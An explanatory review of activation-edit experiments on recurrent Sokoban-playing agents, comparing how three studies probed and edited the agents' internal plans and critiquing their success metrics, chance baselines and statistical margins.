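# Validity of activation edits to the plans of recurrent Sokoban-playing agents

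## The agent, its plan and what an edit is meant to show

An activation edit is a change that an experimenter makes to a neural network's internal values while the network runs, to find out what those values do. The method belongs to interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs. One of its test cases is a kind of recurrent network that has learned to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Simple classifiers can read from the network's internal state where the agent will walk and which way it will push each box, sometimes dozens of moves ahead. Researchers have overwritten parts of this apparent plan and watched whether the agent follows the new one. The difficulty is that the network recomputes its state several times before every move, using a view of the board that the edit does not change.

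Most of the evidence comes from two networks of the same design. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied one in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained the other in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, and Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later analysed it channel by channel in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of all three papers, but the two networks were trained separately, with different inputs.

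### Sokoban and the DRC agent

A Sokoban board is a grid of walls, floor, boxes and target squares, and the agent has to bring every box onto a target. It moves one square up, down, left or right. If the square ahead holds a box, the agent pushes the box one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box blocks it, in which case nothing moves. Because the agent can't pull boxes, a box in a corner stays there permanently, and a push that looks helpful for one box can make the whole level unsolvable many moves before this becomes apparent. This is why the game is used as a benchmark for planning. Both networks were trained on Boxoban, a public collection of computer-generated levels with four boxes and four targets each, which comes in three grades of difficulty (unfiltered, medium and hard).

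The agent uses the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a network design that Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Its training is model-free, meaning that it learns from reward alone and has no built-in model of the game's rules and no built-in search procedure. Guez and colleagues used the agent's behaviour to judge whether it planned. One sign of planning was that it solved considerably more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move.

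An LSTM is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what its memory keeps and what is added to it. The convolutional version arranges this memory as a grid and updates each square from its 3×3 neighbourhood, using the same weights everywhere. In the Sokoban agents, the grid has the same dimensions as the board, so each board square has its own column of numbers in every layer, with 32 for the cell state c and 32 for the output h. A channel is one of the 32 positions in c or h, taken across the whole grid. The c and h of all layers together form the recurrent state, which is the network's entire memory.

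A DRC(D,N) agent has D such layers and runs them N times per move. Both main agents are DRC(3,3). In each move, or step, the agent receives an observation, passes through all three layers three times, and outputs an action. Each pass is called a tick. An encoder turns the observation into a grid of features, which every layer receives at every tick. The second and third layers also receive the h that the layer before them has just computed, while the first layer receives the third layer's h from the previous tick. After the third tick, a small feed-forward network uses the third layer's h to compute the policy (a score for each action) and an estimate of future reward. The agent thus performs nine layer updates between seeing the board and moving, and it begins the next step from the state left by the last update.

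Each layer also receives the average and maximum of its own earlier h over the entire board. Guez and colleagues call this pool-and-inject. It lets information cross the board within a tick, so an edit at one square may affect distant squares.

### What happens to the state in a tick

For every layer, square and channel, the update has this form:

    c_new = f · c_old + i · j
    h_new = o · tanh(c_new)

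The network computes f, i, j and o from the encoded observation, the layer's own old h and the h of the layer below (for the first layer, the last layer's h from the previous tick). Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) give the full equations, in which f and j lie between 0 and 1, while i and o lie between −1 and 1. The factor f sets the fraction of the old cell state that is kept, and the product i · j is new content. The factor o sets how much of the cell state appears in h and with which sign, since o can be negative here, unlike in most LSTMs.

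At each tick, the network rewrites its state by carrying over part of the old c directly and computing the rest of c, and all of h, anew. It does this using an observation in which the boxes, walls and targets are in the same places as before.

If an experimenter adds some amount to c at one square just before a step begins, and f stays at 0.5 there, half of the addition remains after one tick and an eighth after three, counting only direct carry-over. But the edit also changes h, which changes the gates at neighbouring squares on the next tick, and those gates may rebuild the fading addition, spread it or cancel it. An edit to h is not carried over directly, so it lasts only if the gates computed from it produce something similar again. These outcomes depend on the learned weights and the board, so they cannot be determined from the equations alone.

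In the DRC as Guez and colleagues describe it, and in the agent of Bush and colleagues, the policy is computed from both the third layer's h and the encoded observation. The choice of action therefore depends partly on direct input from the unedited board, even when the experimenter has edited the recurrent state.

### Two networks, one design

The two DRC(3,3) agents have the same numbers of layers, ticks and channels, and both trained on the 900,000 unfiltered Boxoban training levels. They differ in most other respects that could affect an edit.

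| | Bush network | Taufeeque network |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 8×8 grid, one of seven symbols per square | 10×10 colour image, one pixel per square |
| Training | 250 million transitions | about 2 billion steps |
| Unfiltered test levels solved | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| Penalty per step | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Actions | four moves, or stay | four moves |
| Where the authors read the plan | c, one layer at a time | c and h of all layers (2024); single channels of h (2025) |

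The difference in board size is smaller than it looks, because the outer ring of the 10×10 image is always wall, which leaves an 8×8 playing area. A transition is one step, so the Taufeeque network had about eight times as much training. The difference in step penalty may matter more, because both agents earn 10 points for finishing a level but the Taufeeque network loses ten times as many points for each extra step. This could make it harder to steer onto a long route than the other agent, though nobody has isolated that effect.

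Training also starts from random weights, so channel 17 may do different jobs in the two networks. A result about where one network stores its plan, or how long the plan persists, is a hypothesis about the other network until someone checks it there.

### Reading the plan with probes

A probe is a linear classifier that learns to predict some labelled property, or concept, from a network's activations. For each class it computes a weighted sum of the activations and picks the class with the highest sum. Bush and colleagues trained probes for two concepts, both attached to individual squares of the board:

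- Agent approach direction records whether the agent will step onto the square later in the episode and, if so, from which direction it will do so the next time.
- Box push direction records whether the agent will push a box off the square later and, if so, in which direction the next such push will go.

Each concept has five classes: the four directions and NEVER. The correct label depends on what the agent does later, so the experimenters could assign it only after the episode ended. Labels for the whole board, read from the state at one moment, form a map of intended routes, which is what "the plan" means in the literature on these agents. More generally, a plan representation is any set of activations that predicts, square by square, where the agent or a box will move later.

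The map shows places but not times. Bush and colleagues also used probes that took in a whole layer to look for the more obvious format, a list with entries such as "the action three steps from now". These probes did only modestly better than probes on the raw observation, so the researchers concluded that the agent does not store its plan as a sequence of timed actions, at least not in a form that a linear classifier can read. To change the plan, an experimenter therefore has to change what the state holds for particular squares.

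Most squares are NEVER, so plain accuracy would overstate how well the probes predict. Bush and colleagues instead report F1, which combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. Their smallest probe uses only the 32 cell-state values at the square being classified. For box push direction, its F1 on the four directions was 0.91 to 0.93 when it read the second layer and 0.80 to 0.90 when it read either of the other two layers. Agent approach direction was harder to predict, with F1 of 0.72 to 0.84 across the layers.

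A probe on the raw observation of the same square scored zero for three of the four directions. This is a weak baseline, since one square's symbol contains almost no information about the future. Probes on 3×3 patches give a fairer comparison. For box pushes, they scored at most 0.42 on the observation and 0.92 to 0.94 on the cell state. For agent moves, they scored at most 0.35 on the observation and 0.85 to 0.87 on the cell state. Even so, the state at a square can draw on the whole board and a 3×3 patch of the observation cannot. The gap therefore shows that the network has computed something about the future and stored it in that square's state, but not what the network does with it.

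When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps before letting it play, the probes' F1 rose over the fifteen ticks, so the agent is still revising the plan that a probe reads at the start of an episode. They also show many examples of unedited plans with a missing or wrong arrow, more often in the agent's path than in the box routes. Later computation almost always corrects these mistakes. If an odd arrow disappears after an edit, that may be the same routine correction.

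Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained similar probes on their own network, using c and h from all three layers at a square, 192 values in total. The probes reached an F1 of 86.4 out of 100 for box directions and 72.3 for agent directions. They also report that the box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. These F1 scores are not directly comparable with the ones above because the test levels came from the hard set and the agent concept differs slightly. Taufeeque and colleagues use the direction in which the agent leaves a square, whereas Bush and colleagues use the direction from which it arrives. When Bush and colleagues tried the leaving direction on their network, the smallest probes predicted it moderately less well.

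### Path channels

A probe mixes many channels. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found that in their network one can often do without it, because single channels of h already have a direction each. They call these path channels. A high activation at a square of a "box right" channel stands for a planned push to the right from that square. (The activations sit a square or two off their true position in many channels, so the authors shift each one before reading it.)

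They inspected all 96 channels of h by hand. Twenty represent box movement in a single direction, and ten represent agent movement in a single direction. Another 29 combine two or more directions. The researchers count these as path channels too, for a total of 59, but only the first 30 meet the strict definition of one channel for one direction. Eight channels represent only the next action, four at the agent's square and four across the whole board for the policy to read. Another eight mark targets, boxes or the agent, and the remaining 21 could not be labelled.

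Some path channels are short-term and others long-term. This distinction lets the plan handle two boxes that must cross the same square in different directions, which would be a problem for a map without times. The long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one has happened, and then the short-term channel takes it over. AUC measures how well a channel predicts a move. It is the probability that the channel is more active at a square where the move later occurs than at one where it does not. Short-term channels have high AUC for moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term channels have high AUC for moves from there to the end of the episode. The next-action channels have an AUC close to 100% for the next move and carry no information about later moves.

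The labels approximate the channels well but not fully. A linear reconstruction of each channel from the visible board and the moves the agent later made correlated with the real activations at 66.4% for box-movement channels and 50.8% for agent-movement channels. With the visible board alone, the correlation stayed below 20%, so most of it depends on the future moves. The paper treats these correlations as lower bounds, because a linear fit to yes-or-no features misses alternatives the agent rejected and activation that builds up gradually. Even so, the label "box right" leaves out a good part of what the channel does, and an experimenter who sets the channel to a chosen value changes that part too.

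Path channels have so far been found in the Taufeeque network and in four more networks that the same authors trained from other random initializations. This makes it likely that the Bush network has them too, though it was not one of those five.

### When a readable plan counts as causal

That a classifier can extract information from a network does not mean that the network uses it. The values might be a by-product, computed on the way to something else. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore proposed in 2024 a definition in two parts. A plan, for them, is a sequence of future actions. Take the network's state z at time t and a simple model m, such as a linear probe, which receives that state together with a possible later board position s at time k and returns an action. The network causally represents its plan if two conditions hold:

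- **Prediction.** The action m returns is, on average, the action the agent takes at the later time: a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k) for k > t.
- **Causality.** If someone modifies z_t so that m reads a different plan, the agent's later actions change to match, and the same relation still holds.

The second condition requires all the agent's later actions to agree with the new reading, so a change in behavior is not enough to meet it.

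In practice, one of the two conditions can be much easier to meet than the other. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and the research question of Bush and colleagues, without the published answers (Chung is an author of both papers). The teams generally used probes to find concepts similar to the published ones, but struggled to use them for effective interventions. The difficulty may lie more with the teams than with the network. However, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect some gap between probing and intervention. A probe learns to predict the future move, so it gives weight to any channel that correlates with that move, including channels that don't help produce it. Editing with a vector taken from the probe then disturbs those channels too.

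### Three claims an edit might support

Papers on these agents tend to move quickly from "the edit changed what the agent did" to "the agent followed the new plan". Bush and colleagues, for instance, write that their interventions make the agent "form and execute" a different plan. Getting from changed behavior to a followed plan involves at least three separate claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

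**Influence** is the claim that the edited activations affect behaviour. A changed action is good evidence for this claim only. Every channel of the third layer's h feeds the policy, and the recurrent loop connects the rest, so a large enough disturbance almost anywhere can alter a move. The clearest example is the next-action channels, which hold only the coming move. Editing them changes that move nearly every time, so they would score highest if changed actions were the test of a plan.

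It is also hard to decide what counts as a change, because a different next move may leave the box routes unchanged. Several first moves often serve the same plan, since the agent can walk around an obstacle on either side before making the same push. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also found that their agent sometimes paces in a circle without touching a box, apparently to gain time for computation.

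**Plan-like influence** is the claim that the activations affect behaviour in the way a plan would. The effect of a plan entry depends on its content and location, and is often delayed. Suppose a box is on open floor with the agent directly to its right, and an edit writes "push right" at the box's square. To push the box right, the agent must stand on its left. If the edited values merely favour the action "right", the agent should step away from the box at once, with no later push expected. If they work as a plan, it should walk around to the far side and push the box several steps later. The effect must also be specific to the plan content. Writing "push up" at the same square should lead to an upward push, and an equally large edit without plan content should lead to neither push.

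**Adoption** is the claim that the network's own updates now maintain the new plan. The network should keep the new route after the experimenter stops writing it, extend it over unedited squares, and remove what is left of the old one. An agent can follow an entire edited route without the network doing any of this. If the experimenter restores the edit at every step, the network may be returning to its old plan each time and then being overwritten, so that the route is in effect a series of separate commands. The 2024 definition links the state at time t to actions well after t, but if the experimenter edits the state again at t+1 and t+2, the action at t+3 is mainly evidence about the latest edit.

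One way to test whether the agent adopted an edited plan is to check whether it later returns to its old route. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) report that after edits towards a worse plan, the agent usually found a better one and followed it. This result is ambiguous, because the agent may have either never adopted the worse plan or adopted it and then rejected it. Bush and colleagues define planning to include evaluating plans, and an agent that evaluated a poor plan it had adopted would also drop it.

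## The published experiments and how they counted success

Most of the evidence about edited Sokoban plans comes from three experiments, one on the Bush network and two on the Taufeeque network. Their success rates range from under 5% to almost 100%, but the researchers defined success differently. In the Bush network experiment, an edit counted as a success if the agent solved the whole level by a route it would not otherwise take. This can be evidence that the edited activations work like a plan. In the Taufeeque network experiments, an edit counted as a success if it changed a single move, which is mostly evidence about whether the activations influence behaviour at all.

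### Steering the agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues built levels by hand, each with a short solution and a similar but longer one. The unedited agent takes the short solution. The researchers edited the cell state in two sets of levels to make the agent take the long one.

In the Agent-Shortcut levels, all boxes and targets lie in one region of the board, and the agent can walk there by a short path or a long one. The edit is meant to change only the agent's path, so it uses vectors from the probe for agent approach direction. In the Box-Shortcut levels, three of the four boxes start next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to a target by a short or a long route. The edit in these levels uses vectors from the probe for box push direction.

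In both sets, the edit has two parts:

- The short-route part adds the probe's vector for NEVER at squares on the short route.
- The directional part adds the vector for one direction at a single square. In Agent-Shortcut levels this is the first square of the long path, and in Box-Shortcut levels it is the square where the box starts.

The researchers repeated the short-route part at every step and the directional part until the agent had entered the square or pushed the box off it. They never wrote the rest of the long route into the state, so the network had to compute it. However, the success rates are for both parts together, and an agent that treats the NEVER squares as blocked might find the long route without the directional part.

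An edit succeeds if the agent solves the level by the long route. This is a demanding rule, because an agent that starts along the long route and then gets a box stuck counts as a failure. Bush and colleagues edited one layer at a time and repeated the experiment with five independently trained probes. These are the average success rates in percent, with the standard deviation across the five probes:

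| Edited layer | Agent-Shortcut | Box-Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 56.2 ± 1.4 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 72.7 ± 1.1 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 80.6 ± 2.4 |

Random vectors of similar size succeeded in 4% to 34% of cases on average, with large differences from one random probe to the next.

In every layer, edits to the box route worked less often than edits to the agent's path. This may be because a long box route is harder to carry out, since the agent has to walk round to a different side of the box and make every extra push correctly. Bush and colleagues also show boards on which the probe, four steps into the episode, decodes the long route as the agent's plan. These are individual examples, and the success rates are based only on what the agent did.

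### Two hundred levels from twenty-five designs

The standard deviations in the table are small, but they measure only how much the result varies between the five trained probes, which were all tested on the same levels. How precisely the results estimate the edit's success rate on new levels depends on how many different levels the researchers tested.

Each set has 200 levels, which Bush and colleagues made by reflecting and rotating 25 designs to get eight versions of each. If the edit fails on one version because, say, the long route has an awkward turn, it may well fail on the other seven, so the 200 results may not be independent.

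The usual 95% margin for a success rate p measured on n independent levels is:

    margin = 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

The Box-Shortcut rate of 80.6% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points if n is 200, which would put the true rate for levels of this kind between roughly 75% and 86%. If n is 25, the margin is about 15.5 points and the range would be roughly 65% to 96%.

The right margin is probably somewhere between the two. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every square, so it treats a pattern much the same way wherever it appears on the board. But nothing in the architecture makes it treat "up" like "left". The Taufeeque network, for example, has three channels for upward box pushes and six for downward ones. A rotated level is therefore a partly new test. Statisticians handle such cases by dividing the number of levels by 1 + (8 − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation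 between the results for two versions of the same design. If ρ were 0.5, to pick a value for illustration, the 200 levels would count as about 44 independent ones, and the margin would be about 12 points. With the results for each level, a researcher could estimate ρ, or avoid needing it by repeatedly drawing whole designs at random, with replacement, and recalculating the success rate each time.

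Even with the widest margin, the edit to layer 3 clearly makes the agent take the long box route in most cases. The ranking of the layers is less certain. On Box-Shortcut levels, editing layer 3 succeeds 7.9 points more often than editing layer 2, slightly less than the margin for a difference between two separate samples of 200. The researchers tested both layers on the same levels, so a level-by-level comparison could be more precise, but the averages alone aren't enough to establish the ranking.

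The Agent-Shortcut result for layer 3, 98.8% with a standard deviation of 0.0, also doesn't quite fit a count of 200 levels. The standard deviation means that all five probes had the same success rate. With 200 levels, that rate could be 98.5% or 99.0%, but not 98.8%. A count of 158 successes in 160 levels would fit. Either the calculation left out some levels or the published figure contains a small error. Neither would change the conclusion.

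### Changing one move on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) wanted a harder test than handcrafted levels, so they edited their agent's plan on standard levels from Boxoban's hard set. Taking one time step at a time, they changed what a probe read from c and h at a single square and recorded whether the agent's action changed accordingly. They edited the box's current square for the box probe and the agent's own square for the agent probe. For each probe, they tried a range of edit strengths and reported the best score.

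Besides the probes for box direction and agent direction, they tested two probes for the order of the agent's tasks. The next-box probe marks the box the agent will move next, and the next-target probe marks the target where it will next place a box.

The researchers scored each probe in two ways. The average score is the share of all edits, out of 24,000 data points, that had the intended effect, and it was 49.3% for the box probe. When the researchers looked at the failures, they noticed that the edit seemed to work only when the new push did not lead to what they call a naive deadlock. For example, a push makes the level unsolvable if it puts the box against a wall that the box would later have to leave to reach its target.

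If the network rejects a push because it is ruinous, the failed edit is only weak evidence against the probe. The plan representation may work, and a later part of the computation may have overridden it. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore introduced the best-case score, for which they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if at least one worked without causing a naive deadlock. The score uses 8,000 data points, which is consistent with three edits at each of 8,000 time steps.

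Best-case scoring also gives the edit three chances where average scoring gives it one, and this raises the score whatever the reason for the failures. If each edit succeeds with probability p, and the three edits at a step succeed or fail independently, then at least one succeeds with probability

    1 − (1 − p)³

The middle column of this table shows the formula applied to each average score, as an illustration. The other two columns are the published results, in percent.

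| Probe | Average score | At least one success in three independent tries | Best-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 49.3 ± 2.0 | 87.0 | 82.5 ± 2.5 |
| Agent direction | 7.1 ± 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.7 ± 0.7 |
| Next box | 5.5 ± 1.0 | 15.6 | 15.1 ± 2.5 |
| Next target | 4.6 ± 0.8 | 13.2 | 13.2 ± 2.0 |

For three of the four probes, the best-case score is within one point of what three independent tries would produce. For box direction, it is 4.5 points below that level, which suggests that failures tend to cluster at certain steps. At 17.5% of the steps, none of the three directions counted as a success.

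The rise from 49.3% to 82.5% is therefore not evidence that the network was avoiding deadlocks. The deadlock explanation may still be correct, since Taufeeque and colleagues based it on watching which edits failed. A more direct test would sort the edits by whether they would cause a naive deadlock and report an average score for each group. If the explanation is right, the box probe should score far above 49.3% on the edits that would not cause one.

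The researchers suggest another cause for the failures. They edited only the current square, so the activations at other squares still contained the old plan and may have conflicted with the new entry. If so, the average score would be low even for harmless pushes, and an edit that also covered the following squares should do better.

As with the mirrored levels, the number of data points overstates the amount of independent evidence, because many steps come from the same episode and share a board. The published margins seem to reflect something like this. They are 95% margins from a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. For 24,000 independent edits with a 49.3% success rate, the margin would be about 0.6 points. The published margin is 2.0 points, which would correspond to about 2,400 independent edits. The researchers may have resampled whole levels,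 or only some of the steps may have been suitable for a box edit.

### Editing the path channels

In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues returned to the same network and edited individual channels of h, without a probe. They collected 10,000 transitions by running the network on Boxoban levels. These were probably from the medium-difficulty validation set, which the paper uses unless it states otherwise. At each transition they changed the activations in a group of channels, following the labels they had given those channels, so that the agent would take a different action from the one it was about to take. The score is the percentage of transitions at which this worked:

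| Edited channels or probe | Score |
|---|---|
| Next action, across the whole board (4 channels) | 99.7 ± 0.2 |
| Next action, at the agent's square (4 channels) | 98.9 ± 0.4 |
| Box movement and agent movement (30 channels) | 88.1 ± 1.9 |
| Box movement (20 channels) | 86.3 ± 2.1 |
| Agent movement (10 channels) | 53.2 ± 2.1 |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5 ± 2.5 |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7 ± 0.7 |

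The next-action channels, which hold only the coming move, have the highest scores. Among the channels that represent longer routes, those for box movement account for most of the edit's effect. Adding the agent-movement channels to the edit raises the score by 1.8 points, which is less than the margin of error of either result. Taufeeque and colleagues say the agent-movement channels score lower because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. The 10,000 transitions include steps at which it was pushing one, so 53.2% probably understates how often the edit works when the agent is not pushing a box.

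The paper compares these results with those of the two probes and concludes that path channels are the better target for an edit. But the probes' scores and margins are identical to the best-case ones from 2024. The researchers seem to have copied them from the earlier experiment, which used hard levels and a different sample of steps.

For box movement, the success rate is 3.8 points higher for channel edits than for probe edits. If both reported margins are 95% margins, the margin on this gap is about 3.3 points, so sampling error could almost explain it, and a difference in the levels used easily could. For agent movement, the gap is 32.5 points, which sampling error can't explain, although easier levels might explain part of it. The evidence that path channels are easier to edit successfully than probe directions therefore comes mostly from agent movement.

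### What a randomly acting agent would score

Taufeeque and colleagues warned in 2024 that a very strong edit can destabilise the agent and make it act at random. Some random moves will match the one the experimenter wanted, so it's useful to know what score random behaviour would produce.

The 2024 paper describes its measure as an average causal effect, meaning the rate of a result with the edit minus the rate without it. This subtraction does not remove successes that occur by chance. If the unedited agent always chooses its highest-scoring action, rerunning it from the same state always gives the original move. The rate of alternative moves without an edit is therefore zero, so subtracting it changes nothing.

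How often a random agent succeeds depends on the exact scoring rule. Suppose that, after an edit, the agent picks one of the four moves with equal probability. The following figures are illustrations of three possible rules:

- If each edit aims at one particular move, and only that move counts, the random agent succeeds in 25% of cases.
- If the experimenter tries three edits, one for each alternative move, and counts a success when at least one produces the move it aimed at, the random agent succeeds in 1 − (3/4)³, or 58%, of cases.
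- If the experimenter makes one edit and counts any move other than the original, the random agent succeeds in 75% of cases.

The published descriptions do not make clear which success rule the path-channel scores use. According to the main text, an edit succeeds if the agent takes "any alternate target action", and the method follows the 2024 paper. This suggests the rule with three tries. But according to an appendix, the edits to the next-action channels cause the agent "to take a random action", which could mean that the researchers picked one target move at random for each transition.

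Which chance level applies matters little for most of the path-channel results, since 86.3% and 99.7% are above all three. It matters much more for the agent-movement channels, whose score of 53.2% is more than twice chance if each edit had one target, but slightly below chance if the researchers counted the best of three.

For box edits, the chance level could also be much lower than any of these figures. If success requires the agent to push the box in the new direction, a random agent will rarely succeed, because an agent can push a box only from directly behind it. Best-case scoring in the 2024 experiment also excludes pushes that cause a naive deadlock, which removes some chance successes. Comparing a published score with chance therefore requires knowing the scoring rule, which readers can check in the appendices or in the code that Taufeeque and colleagues have released.

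The agent-direction probe scored 7.1% on average and 20.7% in the best case, below the random agent's 25% and 58%. It scored below chance because most of the edits left the agent making its original move, whereas a random agent makes a different move three times out of four.

A disturbed agent also might not move randomly. For example, an edit could break the network so that the agent always moves up, whatever direction the experimenter wrote. If the four directions are equally common among the original moves, up differs from the original move at three quarters of the steps. At each of those steps, exactly one of the three edits appears to succeed. The average score is 25%, as for the random agent, but the best-case score is 75%, even though the experimenter has no control over the agent.

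A more informative report would give three rates for each kind of edit: how often the agent made the intended move, how often it kept its original move, and how often it did something else. If an edit controls the agent, the first rate should be high and the third low. In the example of the agent that always moves up, the third rate would be high, which would reveal the problem.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

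The three experiments differ in almost every respect that affects the score:

| | Bush and colleagues (2025) | Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) | Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Bush | Taufeeque | Taufeeque |
| Levels | Handcrafted, with a short and a long solution | Boxoban hard set | Boxoban, probably medium validation set |
| What the researchers edited | c of one layer, at squares on the short route and one square of the long route | c and h, at the current square of the box, target or agent | Groups of labelled channels in h |
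| Unit they counted | One level (200 in each set) | One edit (24,000), or one step with three edits (8,000) | One transition (10,000) |
| Definition of success | The agent solves the level by the long route | The action changes as intended; in the best case, at least one of three directions works without a naive deadlock | The agent takes an alternative target action |
| Range of scores | 56.2–98.8% | 4.6–49.3% average; 13.2–82.5% best case | 53.2–99.7% |

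Taufeeque and colleagues describe their next-action scores in 2025 as the state of the art compared with the probe-based methods of both earlier papers. Their comparison with Bush and colleagues lacks a common measure, because the 99.7% score is for changing the next move and the 98.8% score is for solving a level by a longer path.

A high success rate on single moves may not mean a high success rate on whole routes. If a route required ten edited moves in a row and each edit worked independently, an agent would complete it 23% of the time at the box-movement channels' 86.3% success rate, and 90% of the time at a 98.9% rate. Real edits are not independent, since an agent already on the new route may need little further steering, so these figures only illustrate how much the two kinds of score can differ for the same edit.

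Success rates also depend on the levels used. Bush and colleagues designed theirs so that the alternative route leads to a solution. On a hard Boxoban level, many of the alternative moves at a given step waste time or make the level unsolvable, so a network that plans well should reject them. Tests on the Taufeeque network provide direct evidence for this. The agent-direction probe scored only 7.1% on hard levels, but the researchers also built a simple level with one box next to its target and two equally good paths to it. There, editing with the same probe on the first step was enough to make the agent take whichever path they chose.

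Differences between the experiments may help explain the largest apparent contradiction between the papers. Bush and colleagues redirected the agent's path in 90% to 99% of cases, while Taufeeque and colleagues changed its next move in 7%, even though both used vectors from very similar probes. Bush and colleagues gave the agent a workable alternative, edited many squares and repeated the edit. Taufeeque and colleagues made isolated edits at one square, mostly at steps where the original move was probably better. The networks also differ, notably in the penalty for each step. Nobody has separated these factors by running both methods on the same network and levels.

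Comparisons within one experiment are much safer than comparisons between papers, because the scoring rule and the levels stay the same. For example, the results support the claim that, in the Taufeeque network, editing the box-direction probe changes the agent's moves far more often than editing the agent-direction probe. To compare methods from different papers, a researcher would have to apply both to the same saved states, with the same target moves, and count successes by the same rule.

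## Choosing which part of the state to edit

Researchers have so far edited three parts of the recurrent state: c in one layer, c and h together, and selected channels of h. Anyone planning a new edit has to choose a part of the state, a layer, a moment within the tick and a set of squares. A poor choice can make an edit fail even if the network does use its plan, because the old plan remains in a part of the state that the edit did not change.

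### Cell state or output

In the Taufeeque network, h seems to carry most of the information that passes from one step to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) tested this with mean-ablations, which replace a quantity with its average value so that it no longer carries information about the current level. They ablated each quantity at the first tick of every step, in all layers at once, and measured how much worse the agent performed.

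| Quantity replaced by its average | Loss of performance |
|---|---|
| Cell state c | 21.28 ± 0.04% |
| Forget gate f | 2.66 ± 0.03% |
| Output h | 100% |
| Any one of i, j and o | 100% |

These must be relative losses, because the intact network solves only about 77% of medium-difficulty levels and so can't lose 100 percentage points. A 21% loss would leave it solving about 60% of them.

The network doesn't need most of the old c because the old h is an input to every gate, and the gates then write the plan into c again. The researchers also note that c and h look very similar. They found the forget gate important only in the next-action channels, where it helps accumulate the coming move.

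If an experimenter edits only c before a step begins, the old plan is still in h, and at the first tick the gates write it back into c alongside whatever remains of the edit. Editing h avoids this because it changes the input to the gates at the edited square and its neighbours. In the Taufeeque network, it is therefore better to edit h, or both c and h.

An edit to c could still work there. An ablation removes what c normally carries, but an edit can add much more. Since h is computed as o · tanh(c), a large enough addition to c will usually change h too. Such a success would show that the network responds to c, but not that it normally keeps its plan in c.

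The total loss from ablating h may not come only from losing the plan, because h also holds the positions of targets and boxes and the next action. Taufeeque and colleagues separated these with a more selective ablation, which erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute those channels from the observation and the other channels. On medium-difficulty levels, the solve rate fell by 57.6 ± 2.8% when they did this to the 59 path channels and by 10.5 ± 1.9% when they did it to the other 37. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3 ± 2.4%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

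These results may not hold for the Bush network, where edits to c alone steered the agent in most cases. That network may keep more of its plan in c, or it may work like the Taufeeque network, in which case the edits succeeded because the researchers renewed them at every step and c passed them on to h. The high F1 of probes on c fits both explanations, since c could be a readable copy of a plan that the network mainly carries in h. Repeating the mean-ablations on the Bush network would help decide between them. Taufeeque and colleagues report the ablations for only one of the five networks in which they found path channels.

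### Which layer

The channels that Taufeeque and colleagues labelled by hand are unevenly distributed over the layers. These counts come from their list of channels:

| Type of channel in h | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Agent movement | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Two or more directions combined | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| Next action | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The next-action channels are all in layer 3, whose h the policy reads, while every layer holds part of the box plan. One reason for the repetition is that a 3×3 kernel moves information by only one square per update, so copies in several layers let a plan grow by several squares within a step. The copies make it harder to change the plan by editing one layer, because the new entry has to compete with old entries in the other two.

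The evidence about layers in the Bush network comes from edits. The most informative experiment uses what Bush and colleagues call Cutoff levels, in which a corridor has a target in its entrance square and a box next to that target. A second box and target are at the far end. If the agent immediately pushes the first box onto the nearby target, it blocks the corridor and can no longer solve the level. It must instead push the box out of the way and walk in.

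The researchers made 200 Cutoff levels from 25 designs. The unaided agent solves none of them, but it solves the vast majority if it first gets a few extra steps to compute. The researchers tried to achieve the same result by editing c in one layer:

- The agent-only edit adds a vector from the agent-direction probe at the corridor entrance, for the agent stepping into the corridor.
- The box-only edit adds a vector from the box-direction probe at the first box's square, for pushing that box out of the way.
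- The agent-and-box edit does both.

Each edit was repeated at every tick until the agent moved the first box, and was counted as a success if the agent solved the level. In layer 2, the agent-only edit was highly successful, while the box-only edit did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, the box-only edit was much more successful than the agent-only edit.

A plan to walk through the entrance conflicts with a plan to leave a box there. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects such conflicts in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3. They think layer 3 updates the box routes but does not detect conflicts, because otherwise the agent-only edit should have worked there too.

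The same network's results on the shortcut levels are evidence against a strict division, because edits to the box route usually worked in layer 2 and edits to the agent's path almost always worked in layer 3. The shortcut edits also marked the short route as NEVER, which may be why they worked in layers where the Cutoff edits did not.

It's also hard to tell where the network processes an edit, because the layers feed one another and the edit's effects soon reach all of them. If edits work better at one layer than at another, the layers could be doing different jobs, but it could also be that one probe's vector matches its layer better or that the effect of one edit reaches the policy sooner. Speed matters in Cutoff levels because the agent starts close to the box it must not push onto the target.

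The agent could also solve many of these levels if it were simply given more time. An edit that disrupted its behavior for a few steps would give it the extra computation it needs, even if the edit conveyed no plan. Random vectors can cause such delays too, so comparing the edit's success rate with theirs is more informative than the success rate alone.

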